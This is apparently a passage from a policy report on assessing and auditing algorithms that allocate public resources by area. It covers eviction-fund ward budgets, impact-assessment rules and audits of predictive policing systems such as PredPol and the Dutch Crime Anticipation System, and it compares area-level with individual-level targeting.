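| How serious is it if the system wrongly overlooks people? | Serious for a family just below the cut-off | Serious for the 40 southern households missing from court records, if the assessor knows of them |
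| Can clients challenge the decision? | Yes, if the department sets up a process | There is no decision about a client to challenge |

"Little" would be the wrong answer on economic interests. The south has 80 households that will lose their homes, including the 40 that never reach court, so its €400,000 ward budget provides €5,000 for each. A split by actual need would give every such household in the city about €7,780, so those in the south get over a third less under the ward budget.

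The wording of the questions makes this easy to miss. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the assessment covers effects on individuals or communities. But in the 2025 text, the four questions on rights, on equality and privacy, on health and on economic interests refer only to individuals. Most tenants in the south will never face eviction, so an assessor who pictures a typical one can choose a low answer in good faith. The questions contain no rule for adding up losses across a ward.

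The question about overlooked people suits this case better, but assessors are instructed to pick the lowest score when they don't know the answer. If nobody in the department has counted evictions outside the courts, the assessor picks the lowest score no matter how many there were.

The questions about safeguards can have the opposite effect. Several concern reasons, records and recourse for a client. A team that divides money among wards may not be able to earn those points, which would make it harder to reach the 62 points needed for the deduction.

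Suppose, using invented figures, that the household list scores 95 and the ward budget 70. The list is then at 56%, in Level III, and the budget at 41%, in Level II. If the household team earns the deduction, the list's score falls to about 81, or 48%, which puts both uses in Level II. The two uses might therefore get fairly similar scores, but the scope rule requires 106 answers and a published result for the household list and nothing for the ward budget.

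Low-scoring systems carry few further duties, which is an argument for widening the scope to population-level systems. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that organises the workload on benefit claims show a score of 30 under an older version of the tool. This put the software in Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to clients. If departments assessed population-level systems on the same terms, the harmless ones would require little more than the questionnaire. But the questionnaire takes time, and a large department may run hundreds of forecasts. A threshold based on, for example, the amount of money a system allocates would keep the work manageable.

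### What to add for a population-level system

A department that assesses a ward budget with a form designed for individual cases should add four things.

The assessment should first identify the affected groups, which are not the same as the wards. In the south ward, the people who lose are those whose landlords never go to court, perhaps subtenants or people without a written lease. An assessment that describes only "residents of the south ward" averages these people with their neighbours and so obscures the effect on them. The Canadian question about which groups of clients will suffer the most significant negative effects is a good starting point, provided the assessor also considers people missing from the data.

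The assessment then needs the *baseline allocation*, meaning how the money was divided before. Without it, nobody can tell whether the model has improved anything. Suppose the city used to split the fund equally:

| | North ward | South ward |
|---|---|---|
| Households that will lose their homes | 100 | 80 |
| Equal split (the baseline) | €700,000 | €700,000 |
| Split by the model's totals | €1,000,000 | €400,000 |
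| Split by actual need | €778,000 | €622,000 |

The equal split gave the south about €78,000 too much, while the model gives it €222,000 too little. In this case, a crude rule that needed no data came closer to actual need than a model built on thousands of court records, because the gap in those records is almost entirely on one side of the city.

Existing forms collect some of the relevant information. M-25-21 requires an agency to state a system's expected benefit compared with its existing process. The Canadian questionnaire covers current performance against targets and whether the department considered non-automated alternatives. But a city could answer all of this with figures on cost and speed without revealing that €300,000 had moved from one ward to another.

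Third, the assessment should record that transfer. Because the fund is fixed, any extra money for the north comes from the south, so an assessment that lists only the areas receiving more help is incomplete. The south's loss may be fair, since moving money north would be the purpose of the exercise if the north really had far more evictions. The assessor should therefore say whether each loss is intended and what evidence supports it. The figures in the table's actual-need row are rarely available in advance, but assessors can estimate them roughly from shelter admissions, rent arrears and calls to legal-aid offices, and a later audit can test the estimate.

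Finally, the assessment should describe how residents can object. M-25-21 gives individuals affected by a decision a right to appeal, which a tenant who has received no decision will find hard to use. The memorandum's recommendations on public consultation, such as hearings and requests for comment, are more useful here. So is the Canadian question about whether the department will consult communities that the system will adversely affect.

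Consultation does little good after the money has been spent. A city could publish the proposed split, the data behind it and the previous year's figures a month or two before the budget vote, and name an official who must answer objections in writing. It could also reserve 10% of the fund and give the whole reserve to the south if an objection succeeded. The south would then get €500,000 instead of €400,000, which is still less than it needs, but the extra money would reach tenants in the same year.

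### What European assessments require about groups

Article 27 of the AI Act generally requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must identify the categories of people *and groups* that the system's use is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also describe human oversight and the arrangements for handling complaints. A city that applied these requirements to its ward budget would have to consider the southern tenants.

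Article 27 doesn't apply to the ward budget, because it covers only high-risk systems and the ward budget matches no use in Annex III. Its requirement to consider affected groups therefore applies mainly to systems that decide about individuals, plus a few others such as emergency dispatch. Even for those systems, the deployer doesn't have to compare the new allocation with the old one.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, takes a wider approach. In November 2024, its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor analyses the context, consults the people affected, judges the likely harms and plans how to reduce them. The seriousness of a harm depends partly on how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The method suits population-level systems well because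 a harm can count without a named victim or a formal decision. However, a city under pressure to finish its budget can ignore the method because it is voluntary.

In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University developed a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry. A project team uses it to discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and model they will use, and how they will use the output. The last part covers which fundamental rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether the aim justifies the effect on those rights.

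The early questions are useful for any allocation, because a team that has to explain why it wants to divide money by court filings may notice what the filings leave out. The part on rights is harder to apply. No southern tenant has a right to a particular share of the fund, so the team might conclude that the algorithm affects no rights and that they have nothing to justify. The right to equal treatment could apply if the uncounted households belong disproportionately to one ethnic group, but the team would need data on ethnicity to discover that.

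### California's empty inventory

The wording of a law's scope also determines what a government knows about its own systems. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to inventory high-risk automated decision systems. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human discretionary decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", including those that materially affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

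The news organisation CalMatters reported in 2025 that California's state agencies had declared no high-risk systems for the first inventory. Yet the state's corrections department was using scores that estimate how likely individual prisoners are to reoffend, which is close to the standard example of a high-risk system.

The definition leaves room for such an answer. An agency can say that a score only informs its staff and does not "assist" a decision, or that the official, not the software, causes the effect. The technology department relies largely on agencies' reports, so an empty inventory may reflect how agencies read the law more than what they use.

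The Californian definition isn't limited to decisions about a specific individual, so it could cover a ward budget that materially affects access to housing. But if agencies don't report scores for named prisoners, they are unlikely to report a spreadsheet of ward totals. Broader wording alone would not fix this. Requiring agencies to list the systems they considered but decided not to report, with a sentence explaining each decision, would help more. Federal agencies must already publish a similar summary when they decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. With such a list, a tenants' association could at least see that the ward model exists and dispute the reason for leaving it out.

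## Auditing systems that allocate by place or group

Auditors of systems that score people usually compare the systems' errors between groups. If a tool flags tenants for help, for example, an auditor can check whether it misses a larger share of at-risk tenants in one ethnic group than in another. This method works poorly for systems that divide money or patrols among areas, because an area's share can be unfair even when every prediction is correct.

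Suppose the city's eviction model predicts next year's court filings without error for every household and ethnic group. The south ward still gets €222,000 too little, because 40 of its evictions never reach court. An auditor who checked the model against court records would find nothing wrong.

The auditor of such a system has to make four choices:

- which areas to compare;
- how to measure need without relying on the system's own data;
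- which other allocation to compare the system's allocation with;
- how to trace the effects to residents.

Most of the published evidence comes from policing, and much of it concerns PredPol, an American program that predicts where crimes will happen. According to the news organisation The Markup (2021), professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol from an algorithm that predicts earthquake aftershocks. It recommends 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol during a particular shift, and it uses no data on race.

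The aftershock idea is that a crime makes another one nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the predicted crime rate in an area at time *t*:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its past crimes, at times *t*ᵢ. The parameter *θ* sets how much each crime adds, and *ω* sets how fast the effect fades. If *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the predicted rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by about 0.007 ten days later. The past crimes come from police records, so the formula predicts where police will record crime, which may differ from where crime happens.

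### Which areas to compare

In 2021 The Markup published an analysis of 5.9 million PredPol predictions that the news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The predictions covered 38 American cities and counties. The reporters wanted to know who lived where the software recommended patrols. Recent figures on race and income existed only for census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents and cover much more area than PredPol's squares.

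In each of the 38 jurisdictions, The Markup compared the 5% of block groups that received the most predictions with the jurisdiction as a whole. These block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents in 32 jurisdictions and a higher proportion of white residents in eight. In 27 jurisdictions, they had a higher proportion of households earning less than $45,000 a year.

The reporters then repeated part of the analysis for single blocks. The only figures at that scale came from the 2010 census, so they used 135 block groups whose make-up had changed little since. Of these, 46 had a white majority, and in 36 of those the predictions fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents than the block group overall. In one majority-white block group in Los Angeles, every prediction was for a block where almost everyone was Latino. An auditor working only with block groups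 would have counted those predictions as falling on a majority-white area.

Using a larger area can obscure who is affected by predictions. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for places such as shopping-centre car parks in wealthier, whiter neighbourhoods. The analysis attributed these predictions to nearby residents, although shoppers and staff were the most likely to meet a patrol there.

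A statistical result can change when someone redraws the boundaries, which geographers call the *modifiable areal unit problem*. There is no single correct scale, so an auditor should test at least two and report the results for each. One scale should be as close as possible to the unit of decision, which for PredPol is the square.

The Markup's analysis is strong evidence of where PredPol's software recommended patrols, but it doesn't show whether those recommendations were wrong. PredPol's chief executive replied that some areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime, and The Markup had no independent measure of crime with which to test that claim.

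### Measuring need independently

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) used such a measure for drug crime in Oakland, California. The researchers ran police records through a published version of PredPol's algorithm. They compared the places it recommended for patrols with their estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and the city's demographics.

Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as in other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The survey-based map, by contrast, showed estimated drug use across the whole city. The simulated patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though surveys find that the two groups use drugs at similar rates.

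Ensign and colleagues reused the data for three parts of the city:

| Part of Oakland | Incidents on record | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Area with the most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Area with the second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Area chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

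PredPol's chief executive objected that the company did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). That is a fair reason not to apply the Oakland result to burglary, which victims usually report. But some police departments did use the software for drug crime. The Markup counted nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey.

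Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data were also a version of the police department's crime reports. A drug offence usually has no victim to report it, so a crime report often exists only because an officer was there.

The Oakland study simulated what an algorithm would recommend from a given set of records. No officer acted on the predictions, so the study can't show how many more people the police would have stopped. Its measure of need also depends on people honestly answering a survey about illegal drugs. For violent crime, an auditor could measure need with hospital admissions or victim surveys instead.

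### How the feedback loop works

Lum and Isaac also simulated what happens when police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them and the algorithm then learns from the records of that crime. The forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

In the earlier example of the eastern and western districts, the loop began with unequal patrols, but chance alone can start it. Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but the police happen to have recorded 11 incidents in A and 10 in B. Each day they send every patrol to the area with the higher count, where the patrols record five more incidents, and nobody records any in the other area.

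| | Records in A | Records in B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 |
| After 1 day | 16 | 10 |
| After 5 days | 36 | 10 |
| After 10 days | 61 | 10 |

Area A has half the crime but now has 86% of the records, and a simple accuracy check would show that the forecast was right every day.

Real police forces rarely send every patrol to one place, so Ensign and colleagues modelled a more realistic case with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for records in A and black balls for records in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the police patrol the matching area. If the patrol discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

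If the two areas have equal crime, the proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting numbers, so the police never learn that the areas are equal, however long they continue. With 11 red balls and 10 black ones, A's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 10. The average is 52%, but any one run could easily end at 40% or 65%.

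The result is more extreme if the areas differ even slightly. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair division would send about 48% of patrols to A and 52% to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn instead ends up sending all of them to B.

Crimes that residents report weaken this loop, because they enter the records whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the urn model, A's long-run share of patrols is then:

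*x* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √[((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *sκ*]

In this formula, *s* is the share A should get, and *κ* is the total weight of reported crime in both areas divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime between B and A. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example of 10% and 11%, *κ* is 21 and A gets 46.4% of patrols, slightly less than the correct 47.6%. For the two Oakland areas with the most records, the first area gets about 60% of patrols under the same formula, compared with a correct share of 56.7%. It would get 100% if only discovered crimes were counted.

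An auditor should therefore ask early on how many of a system's records come from residents and how many from officers on patrol. However, the result assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally readily. It also comes from the urn model, and when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, the feedback loop persisted even with many reported incidents.

The correction is to draw a second ball before adding a new one, and to add the new one only if the two colours differ. In practice, the police would keep each incident that patrols discover with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go elsewhere. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and half the patrols in each area discover a crime. The police record 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. They then keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves an average of 4.5 in each. They keep all reports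 from residents.

A police force could apply this filter without access to the software's code, because it changes only the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. The forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs without the filter, but with it they varied around the correct division, though they were still noisy.

The filter works only if some patrols go to every area. In the ten-day example, all patrols went to A, so the filter would discard every new record and the police would learn nothing about B. The filter also depends on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per hour in A, the remaining records will still overstate crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail when discovered and reported incidents do not follow the true crime rate.

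### What to compare the system with

Like an impact assessment, an audit needs a baseline to compare the system with. The best evidence from such a comparison comes from field trials of PredPol in Los Angeles, which also support the system more than any other study described here. Mohler and colleagues published the main results in 2015. On days chosen at random, officers received a map drawn by the algorithm instead of one drawn by the police department's own crime analysts. This random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between neighbourhoods or seasons explain the results.

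The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2019) summarises findings that crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm chose as in those the analysts chose. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction with the analysts' maps.

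Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the same experiment to look for bias in arrests. They found no statistically significant difference in the proportion of minorities among people arrested under the two kinds of map. Arrests were more frequent in the algorithm's locations, but the higher crime rates there appeared to explain this.

These trials can show whether the algorithm did better or worse than the analysts, but not whether either map was fair. Both maps were based on past police records, so if those records overstated crime in a Latino neighbourhood, police would patrol there under either map and the trial would show no difference. Arrest figures also leave out people whom the police stopped and released. Because the two maps alternated within the same areas, records from one could influence the other, which makes the trials a poor test of a feedback loop that builds up over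 years. PredPol's founders were among the researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to between 200% and 400% as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents to between 150% and 250%. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

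People in every ward want more rent assistance from the eviction fund, but a patrol can benefit someone who fears burglary and burden a teenager whom officers keep stopping. An auditor has to count both effects, because a disparity in patrols alone doesn't establish which group is worse off.

The lack of a comparison matters even more for a test of accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions from 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type later reported to the police, a success rate below 0.5%.

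The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) had to exclude every location that officers visited, because if no crime occurred there, the prediction might have been wrong or the visit might have prevented the crime. Excluding them required records of the visits, and only Plainfield supplied these for a long enough period.

For a commander, a rate below 0.5% means that officers would have to visit more than 230 locations to be in the right place for one crime. But crime in any given six-acre square during one shift is rare, so the rate has to be compared with chance. A rate of 0.4% would be four times better than chance if squares chosen at random would have matched a crime 0.1% of the time, but no better than chance if they would have matched 0.4% of the time. The Plainfield figure alone doesn't show which is true, whereas the Los Angeles trials included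 a comparison.

### Tracing the effects to residents

Even a badly biased map harms nobody if officers ignore it. The Markup tried to find out what police did with PredPol's recommendations. It sent more than 100 public-records requests, but only 11 police agencies supplied any of the arrest data it needed. In their jurisdictions, arrest rates at the predicted locations were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day, so the reporters did not claim that the predictions caused arrests.

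The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General had far better access, including location data from police vehicles. In January 2019, officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol locations. About 74% lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. Two-thirds of the locations had ten visits or fewer that month. Most residents of the predicted squares seem to have experienced little more than an occasional passing police car.

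But the data had serious faults. The two locations where officers spent the most time both contained police facilities. Two systems meant to measure the same thing also gave very different totals for 2018. One recorded 3,877 hours of patrol in the Devonshire area and 9 in Harbor, while the other recorded 901 and 373. The office decided against a more detailed comparison of patrol time with crime, and could not say whether PredPol reduced crime.

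The same review covered a second programme, LASER, which targeted places and people. The police drew 40 zones around clusters of gun-related crime. Their systems recorded 138,498 hours in these zones in 2018, but parked, empty cars accounted for 51% of that time. Violent crime in the zones fell by 5% from 2017 to 2018, compared with 4% outside them. In seven of the 13 police areas with zones in both years, the zones did better than their surroundings, and in the other six they did the same or worse.

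A gap of one percentage point is weak evidence that the zones worked. The police had also chosen places where recorded crime was unusually high, and such places often improve without intervention. The police would have needed to leave some similar places alone to separate the two effects.

LASER also kept a list of people it called "chronic offenders". Staff were supposed to score candidates on a points system, which gave, for example, five points for each violent arrest in the past two years, and select those with the most points. The office could check this person by person. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Among those with detailed records, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Some police areas had ignored the points system and relied on suggestions from officers.

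The office could not do a comparable check on zones, because commanders could change the boundaries at their discretion and no written standard defined a wrong zone. It recommended disclosure and an appeal process for people on the list, and written rules on how to choose zones and what officers should do in them.

The review also shows how much a test for racial bias depends on its benchmark. About 53% of the people active on the list were Latino and 31% were Black, compared with 49% and 34% of people arrested for violent crimes. The office described these figures as roughly similar. The comparison is useful for checking whether staff added bias when they chose from the arrest records, but it can't reveal bias in the arrests themselves.

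After the review, the police department said it would end the list and rework its place-based strategies, Courthouse News reported. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported further changes to PredPol that October. The department stopped using the software in April 2020.

### Checking the controls instead of the outcomes

An auditor without data on patrols can still examine how an organisation manages its system. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) took this approach. The auditors chose algorithms from different fields that had a large effect on the public or carried a high risk. Some informed decisions about individuals, such as whether an applicant should receive housing benefit, while the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) forecast where and when incidents were likely.

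The auditors tested all nine algorithms against the same framework, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on one or more important points. Six failed. The three that passed were technically simple. One links number plates to addresses so that traffic fines reach the right person.

CAS failed on several points. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, explains that the police had not checked the system for bias or assessed its effects on privacy. They had also collected nationality data that the system did not use. The auditors warned that the forecasts would probably be skewed if the police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past.

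This does not establish that CAS was biased. The auditors did not compare its forecasts with an independent measure of crime or follow patrols to see whom they affected. They found that the police had no way of knowing whether it was biased, which is a good reason to require a test. Their method works for very different systems and doesn't depend on good outcome data. However, the recommended check compares results between groups of people, which makes it less suited to a population-level system. For a crime map, someone still has to choose the areas and the measure of need.

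The Dutch justice minister disputed part of the result, telling parliament that the auditors had wrongly applied the GDPR to police data, which a separate law governs (Tweede Kamer, 2022). This is a reasonable objection to the finding on the privacy assessment, but it doesn't affect the finding that the bias check was missing.

According to a later answer in Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), CAS used crimes that residents and businesses had reported and, until 2022, neighbourhood statistics such as income and age. If so, patrols had little direct influence on the system's data, and the feedback loop should have been much weaker than in the Oakland simulation. But people in some neighbourhoods may be less willing than others to go to the police, and CAS would then have underestimated crime there. The police could have tested this by comparing reports with a victim survey.

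### An audit of school funding

Auditors can apply the same reasoning outside policing. Under a programme called Title I, the United States government gives money to school districts, largely according to estimates of how many children in each live in poverty. Steed and colleagues examined those estimates in *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2022).

The estimates can contain ordinary statistical error, since they rely partly on surveys of a sample of households. They can also contain privacy noise, which is small random changes that a statistical agency makes to its figures so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. Critics of the Census Bureau feared that this noise would distort funding.

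Steed and colleagues simulated many plausible versions of the data, recalculated the grants each time and compared the results with the grants that error-free data would have produced. The privacy noise they tested shifted money between districts, but ordinary statistical error shifted far more and particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups. Changes to the funding rules could reduce the harm from both.

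A threshold in a funding formula can turn a small data error into a large loss. Suppose a district has 1,000 children, of whom 150 are poor, and a grant of $200 per poor child goes only to districts with a poverty rate of at least 15%. The district should receive $30,000, but if the estimate is 148 poor children, it receives nothing. The same error would cost the district far less if the grant phased in gradually between 10% and 20%. An auditor should test the funding formula as well as the data.

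The same test would be easy to run on the city's ward budget. If the north ward's 100 predicted filings could be off by 10 in either direction, the south ward's share of the €1.4 million would range from about €373,000 to €431,000. The auditor could report this range to the council.

Both figures are far below the €622,000 that the south needs. Adding random error to the count of court filings does not add the evictions that never reach court, so every simulated version omits them. This kind of audit measures how much known errors matter, but it has to be combined with an independent measure of need to find unknown ones.

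### Place-based policing in 2025 and 2026

The best-known audits are of systems that no longer operate. The company that made PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot sensors and patrol software, took over some of its staff and technology. The audit results are still useful evidence about methods and typical faults, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a current product has the same accuracy or bias.

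According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the Dutch police began phasing out the system on 1 December 2025, after ten years. The entry also lists a fundamental-rights assessment of the type Utrecht University developed for the Dutch government.

The justice minister explained the decision to parliament in March 2026. It had been unclear exactly what CAS added to police work, its criteria no longer met current standards, and repairing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. The minister also said that the police had received no indication of actual discrimination, though Amnesty International had raised concerns. This is weak reassurance, because a resident who sees more patrol cars can't tell that they were sent because of a forecast. The minister accepted that CAS may have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods.

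The minister saw no need for restrictions beyond the AI Act, which mostly leaves crime maps in its lowest tier. Other Dutch systems may be just as hard to assess. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, which said they had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register. The auditors also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

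In August 2025 the British government announced a programme to build a real-time crime map of England and Wales by 2030. The map would combine data from the police, councils and social services, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. It would describe places, but its forecasts could depend heavily on who lives there. An auditor would need to measure how much a street's score changes when one known offender moves in.

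*Automated Racism* (2025), a report by Amnesty International UK, called for a ban on predictive policing and found that most British police forces had used place-based systems. This count shows how widespread the tools are, but not how many extra stops they cause. To measure that, researchers would need the kind of patrol records that most American police departments refused to give The Markup.

The British programme could make such records available from the start. If police log the length and outcome of each visit to a predicted location, an auditor can trace the forecasts to the people they affect. If police also choose a small share of patrol locations at random, the auditor can compare these fairly with the predicted locations, and the software will keep receiving data from places it would not have selected.

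## Choosing between targeting areas and targeting persons

The AI Act places far fewer duties on a system that divides money among wards than on one that picks households. A city can avoid the heavier duties by giving up its household list and sending caseworkers to the neediest areas. How much tenants lose from that choice depends on how need is spread across the city and how much the household list costs to produce.

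### Need between areas and within them

Variation in need has two parts. *Between-area* variation is the difference between area averages, and *within-area* variation is the difference among people in the same area. The two wards in the earlier example have 1,000 households each, with 20% at risk of eviction in ward A and 10% in ward B, or 15% overall.

If an at-risk household counts as 1 and any other as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Each ward's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between wards is 0.05² = 0.0025. The other 0.125 is within wards. Differences between wards therefore account for only about 2% of the variation in risk.

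Even so, a random visit in ward A is a third more likely to reach an at-risk household than a random visit across both wards. If all 300 at-risk households lived in ward A, the ward would account for about 18% of the variation, and a random visit there would be twice as likely to reach one as a random visit across both wards.

The variation within areas limits how much a household model could add. Such a model can use rent arrears or earlier court cases, but today's records cannot show that a tenant will lose their home next spring because of an illness.

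### When a household model pays for itself

Suppose the city can afford 200 caseworker visits. If caseworkers visit random households in ward A, they reach 40 that are at risk. If they visit the 200 households that a household-level model ranks highest, and 35% of those are at risk, they reach 70.

But the city has to pay for the model out of the same budget. If building it costs as much as 100 visits, caseworkers can make only 100 visits and reach 35 at-risk households, five fewer than with no model at all. The break-even cost *c*, measured in visits, is the cost at which both methods reach the same number:

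0.35 × (200 − *c*) = 0.20 × 200

This gives 200 − *c* ≈ 114, so *c* is about 86 visits. For a budget of *B* visits, an area where a share *a* of households is at risk, and a model whose top-ranked cases are at risk at rate *m*, the formula is:

*c* = *B*(1 − *a*/*m*)

In this city the model is worth up to 43% of the budget. A perfect model would be worth up to 80%, or 160 visits.

Much of a model's cost is fixed, so a large programme can justify it more easily. If the model costs as much as 100 visits, it pays for itself once the budget exceeds about 233 visits, provided that the share of households at risk stays at 35% further down the ranking. In practice that share usually falls, which raises the break-even budget.

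Regulation increases the resources needed to use a model. Suppose building the model takes the resources for 70 visits, and documentation, testing and human oversight take the resources for another 30. Caseworkers using the model would reach about 45 at-risk households without those duties and 35 with them. A city that wanted to reach as many as possible would therefore choose ward A and reach 40, so about five at-risk households would miss a visit because of the duties. But the required testing might show that the model's real hit rate was 25%, in which case ward A would have been the better choice even without the duties.

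### Inequality between areas

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) work out a general version of this comparison. They divide a population into units of equal size, such as schools or neighbourhoods. Each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1. Help raises it by a fixed amount *δ*, but never above 1, so people who start above 1 − *δ* gain less than *δ*.

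An agency using individual-level allocation pays a price *p* for predictions and spends the rest of its budget on the people with the lowest predicted welfare. An agency using unit-level allocation buys no predictions and helps the units with the smallest share of people above 1 − *δ*.

In the simplest case, these shares are spread evenly around an average *ρ̄*, from *ρ̄*(1 − *g*) to *ρ̄*(1 + *g*). A larger *g* means more inequality between units. If the agency helps everyone in the units it chooses, it does at least as well as with perfect individual predictions whenever:

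*p*/*B* ≥ *ρ̄*[1 − *g*(1 − *B*/*C*)]

Here *B* is the budget and *C* is the cost of helping the whole population. Suppose half the population would gain less than the full amount and the budget covers 10% of people. If the units' shares range from 40% to 60%, then *g* is 0.2, and unit-level allocation is sure to do better once predictions cost at least 41% of the budget. If the shares range from 20% to 80%, this threshold falls to 23%. If the budget then grows to cover half the population, the threshold rises to 35%.

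The case for individual prediction is strongest when areas are similar and the budget is large. An agency with a small budget gains less from individual prediction because it can spend all its money in the few worst-off areas, where most people need help.

Shirali and colleagues illustrated the result with calculations from census data on household income in school districts, rather than a trial of an aid programme. They assumed that prediction would use up 20% of the budget. Unit-level allocation performed better in eight districts around Los Angeles and in large districts in New York State, but worse in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's.

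Two assumptions favor unit-level allocation in these examples. The first is that local administrators can leave out the best-off 30% of people in each district, at no cost and with almost no mistakes. This is also a choice among individuals, made by school staff instead of software. The second, in the basic model, is that everyone below the threshold gains equally, so reaching the very poorest first adds no benefit. Shirali and colleagues relax this second assumption in an extension and get similar results, but only if the benefit of help changes gradually with welfare.

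In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) object that the first assumption does not fit door-to-door outreach, because canvassers don't know whom to skip. Using eviction records from St. Louis, they simulated canvassers who visited either every property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions or only properties a model had flagged as high-risk. They assumed that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%. With a budget for three whole neighbourhoods in St. Louis County, the targeted visits would prevent about 67 evictions and the neighbourhood visits about 12.

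Evictions are rare even in the bad neighbourhoods of St. Louis, and high-risk properties were scattered across many of them. This makes area targeting less effective than one might expect in one of the most segregated cities in the United States. In the county, about 25% of flagged properties had an eviction filing, compared with 0.5% of the rest.

The simulation accounted for the canvassers' travel but not for building the model. The comparison also depends on the details of the outreach rules, since the 2024 simulation by Mashiat and colleagues showed a gain of only 8.5% over a neighbourhood rule. J-PAL's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Eviction Prevention for Low-Income Tenants* describes a pilot that will develop and evaluate such outreach, which may provide field evidence.

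### Better predictions or more places

An agency can also keep a rough method and help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares this option with improving the predictions, judging a programme by the share of the worst-off people it finds.

The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from slightly more capacity divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. An agency should add capacity if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of better prediction, is below this ratio. For example, if the ratio is 3, the agency should add capacity when an extra percentage point of capacity costs twice as much as an extra point of accuracy, but improve the model when it costs four times as much.

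They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. In their mathematical model, which assumes normally distributed outcomes and errors, the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 15% and 85% and the programme has no more places than there are people in the target group. Many public programmes are in that range. Better prediction is most valuable when an agency knows almost nothing about who is in need or when its system is already close to perfect.

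The researchers then used German records on 274,515 jobseekers to predict how long each would stay unemployed. Their model had an R² of 15%. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year. If an employment office used the model to select 10% of jobseekers, it would find 28% of these long-term cases. Selecting 25% would find 56% of them, and finding three-quarters would require selecting about 40%.

A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off than the complex model. An agency with no model therefore has much more to gain from adopting a simple one than from later replacing it with a complex one. In some places, area averages could serve as the simple model. The analysis assumes that a wrong selection is harmless, so it does not apply to fraud inspections.

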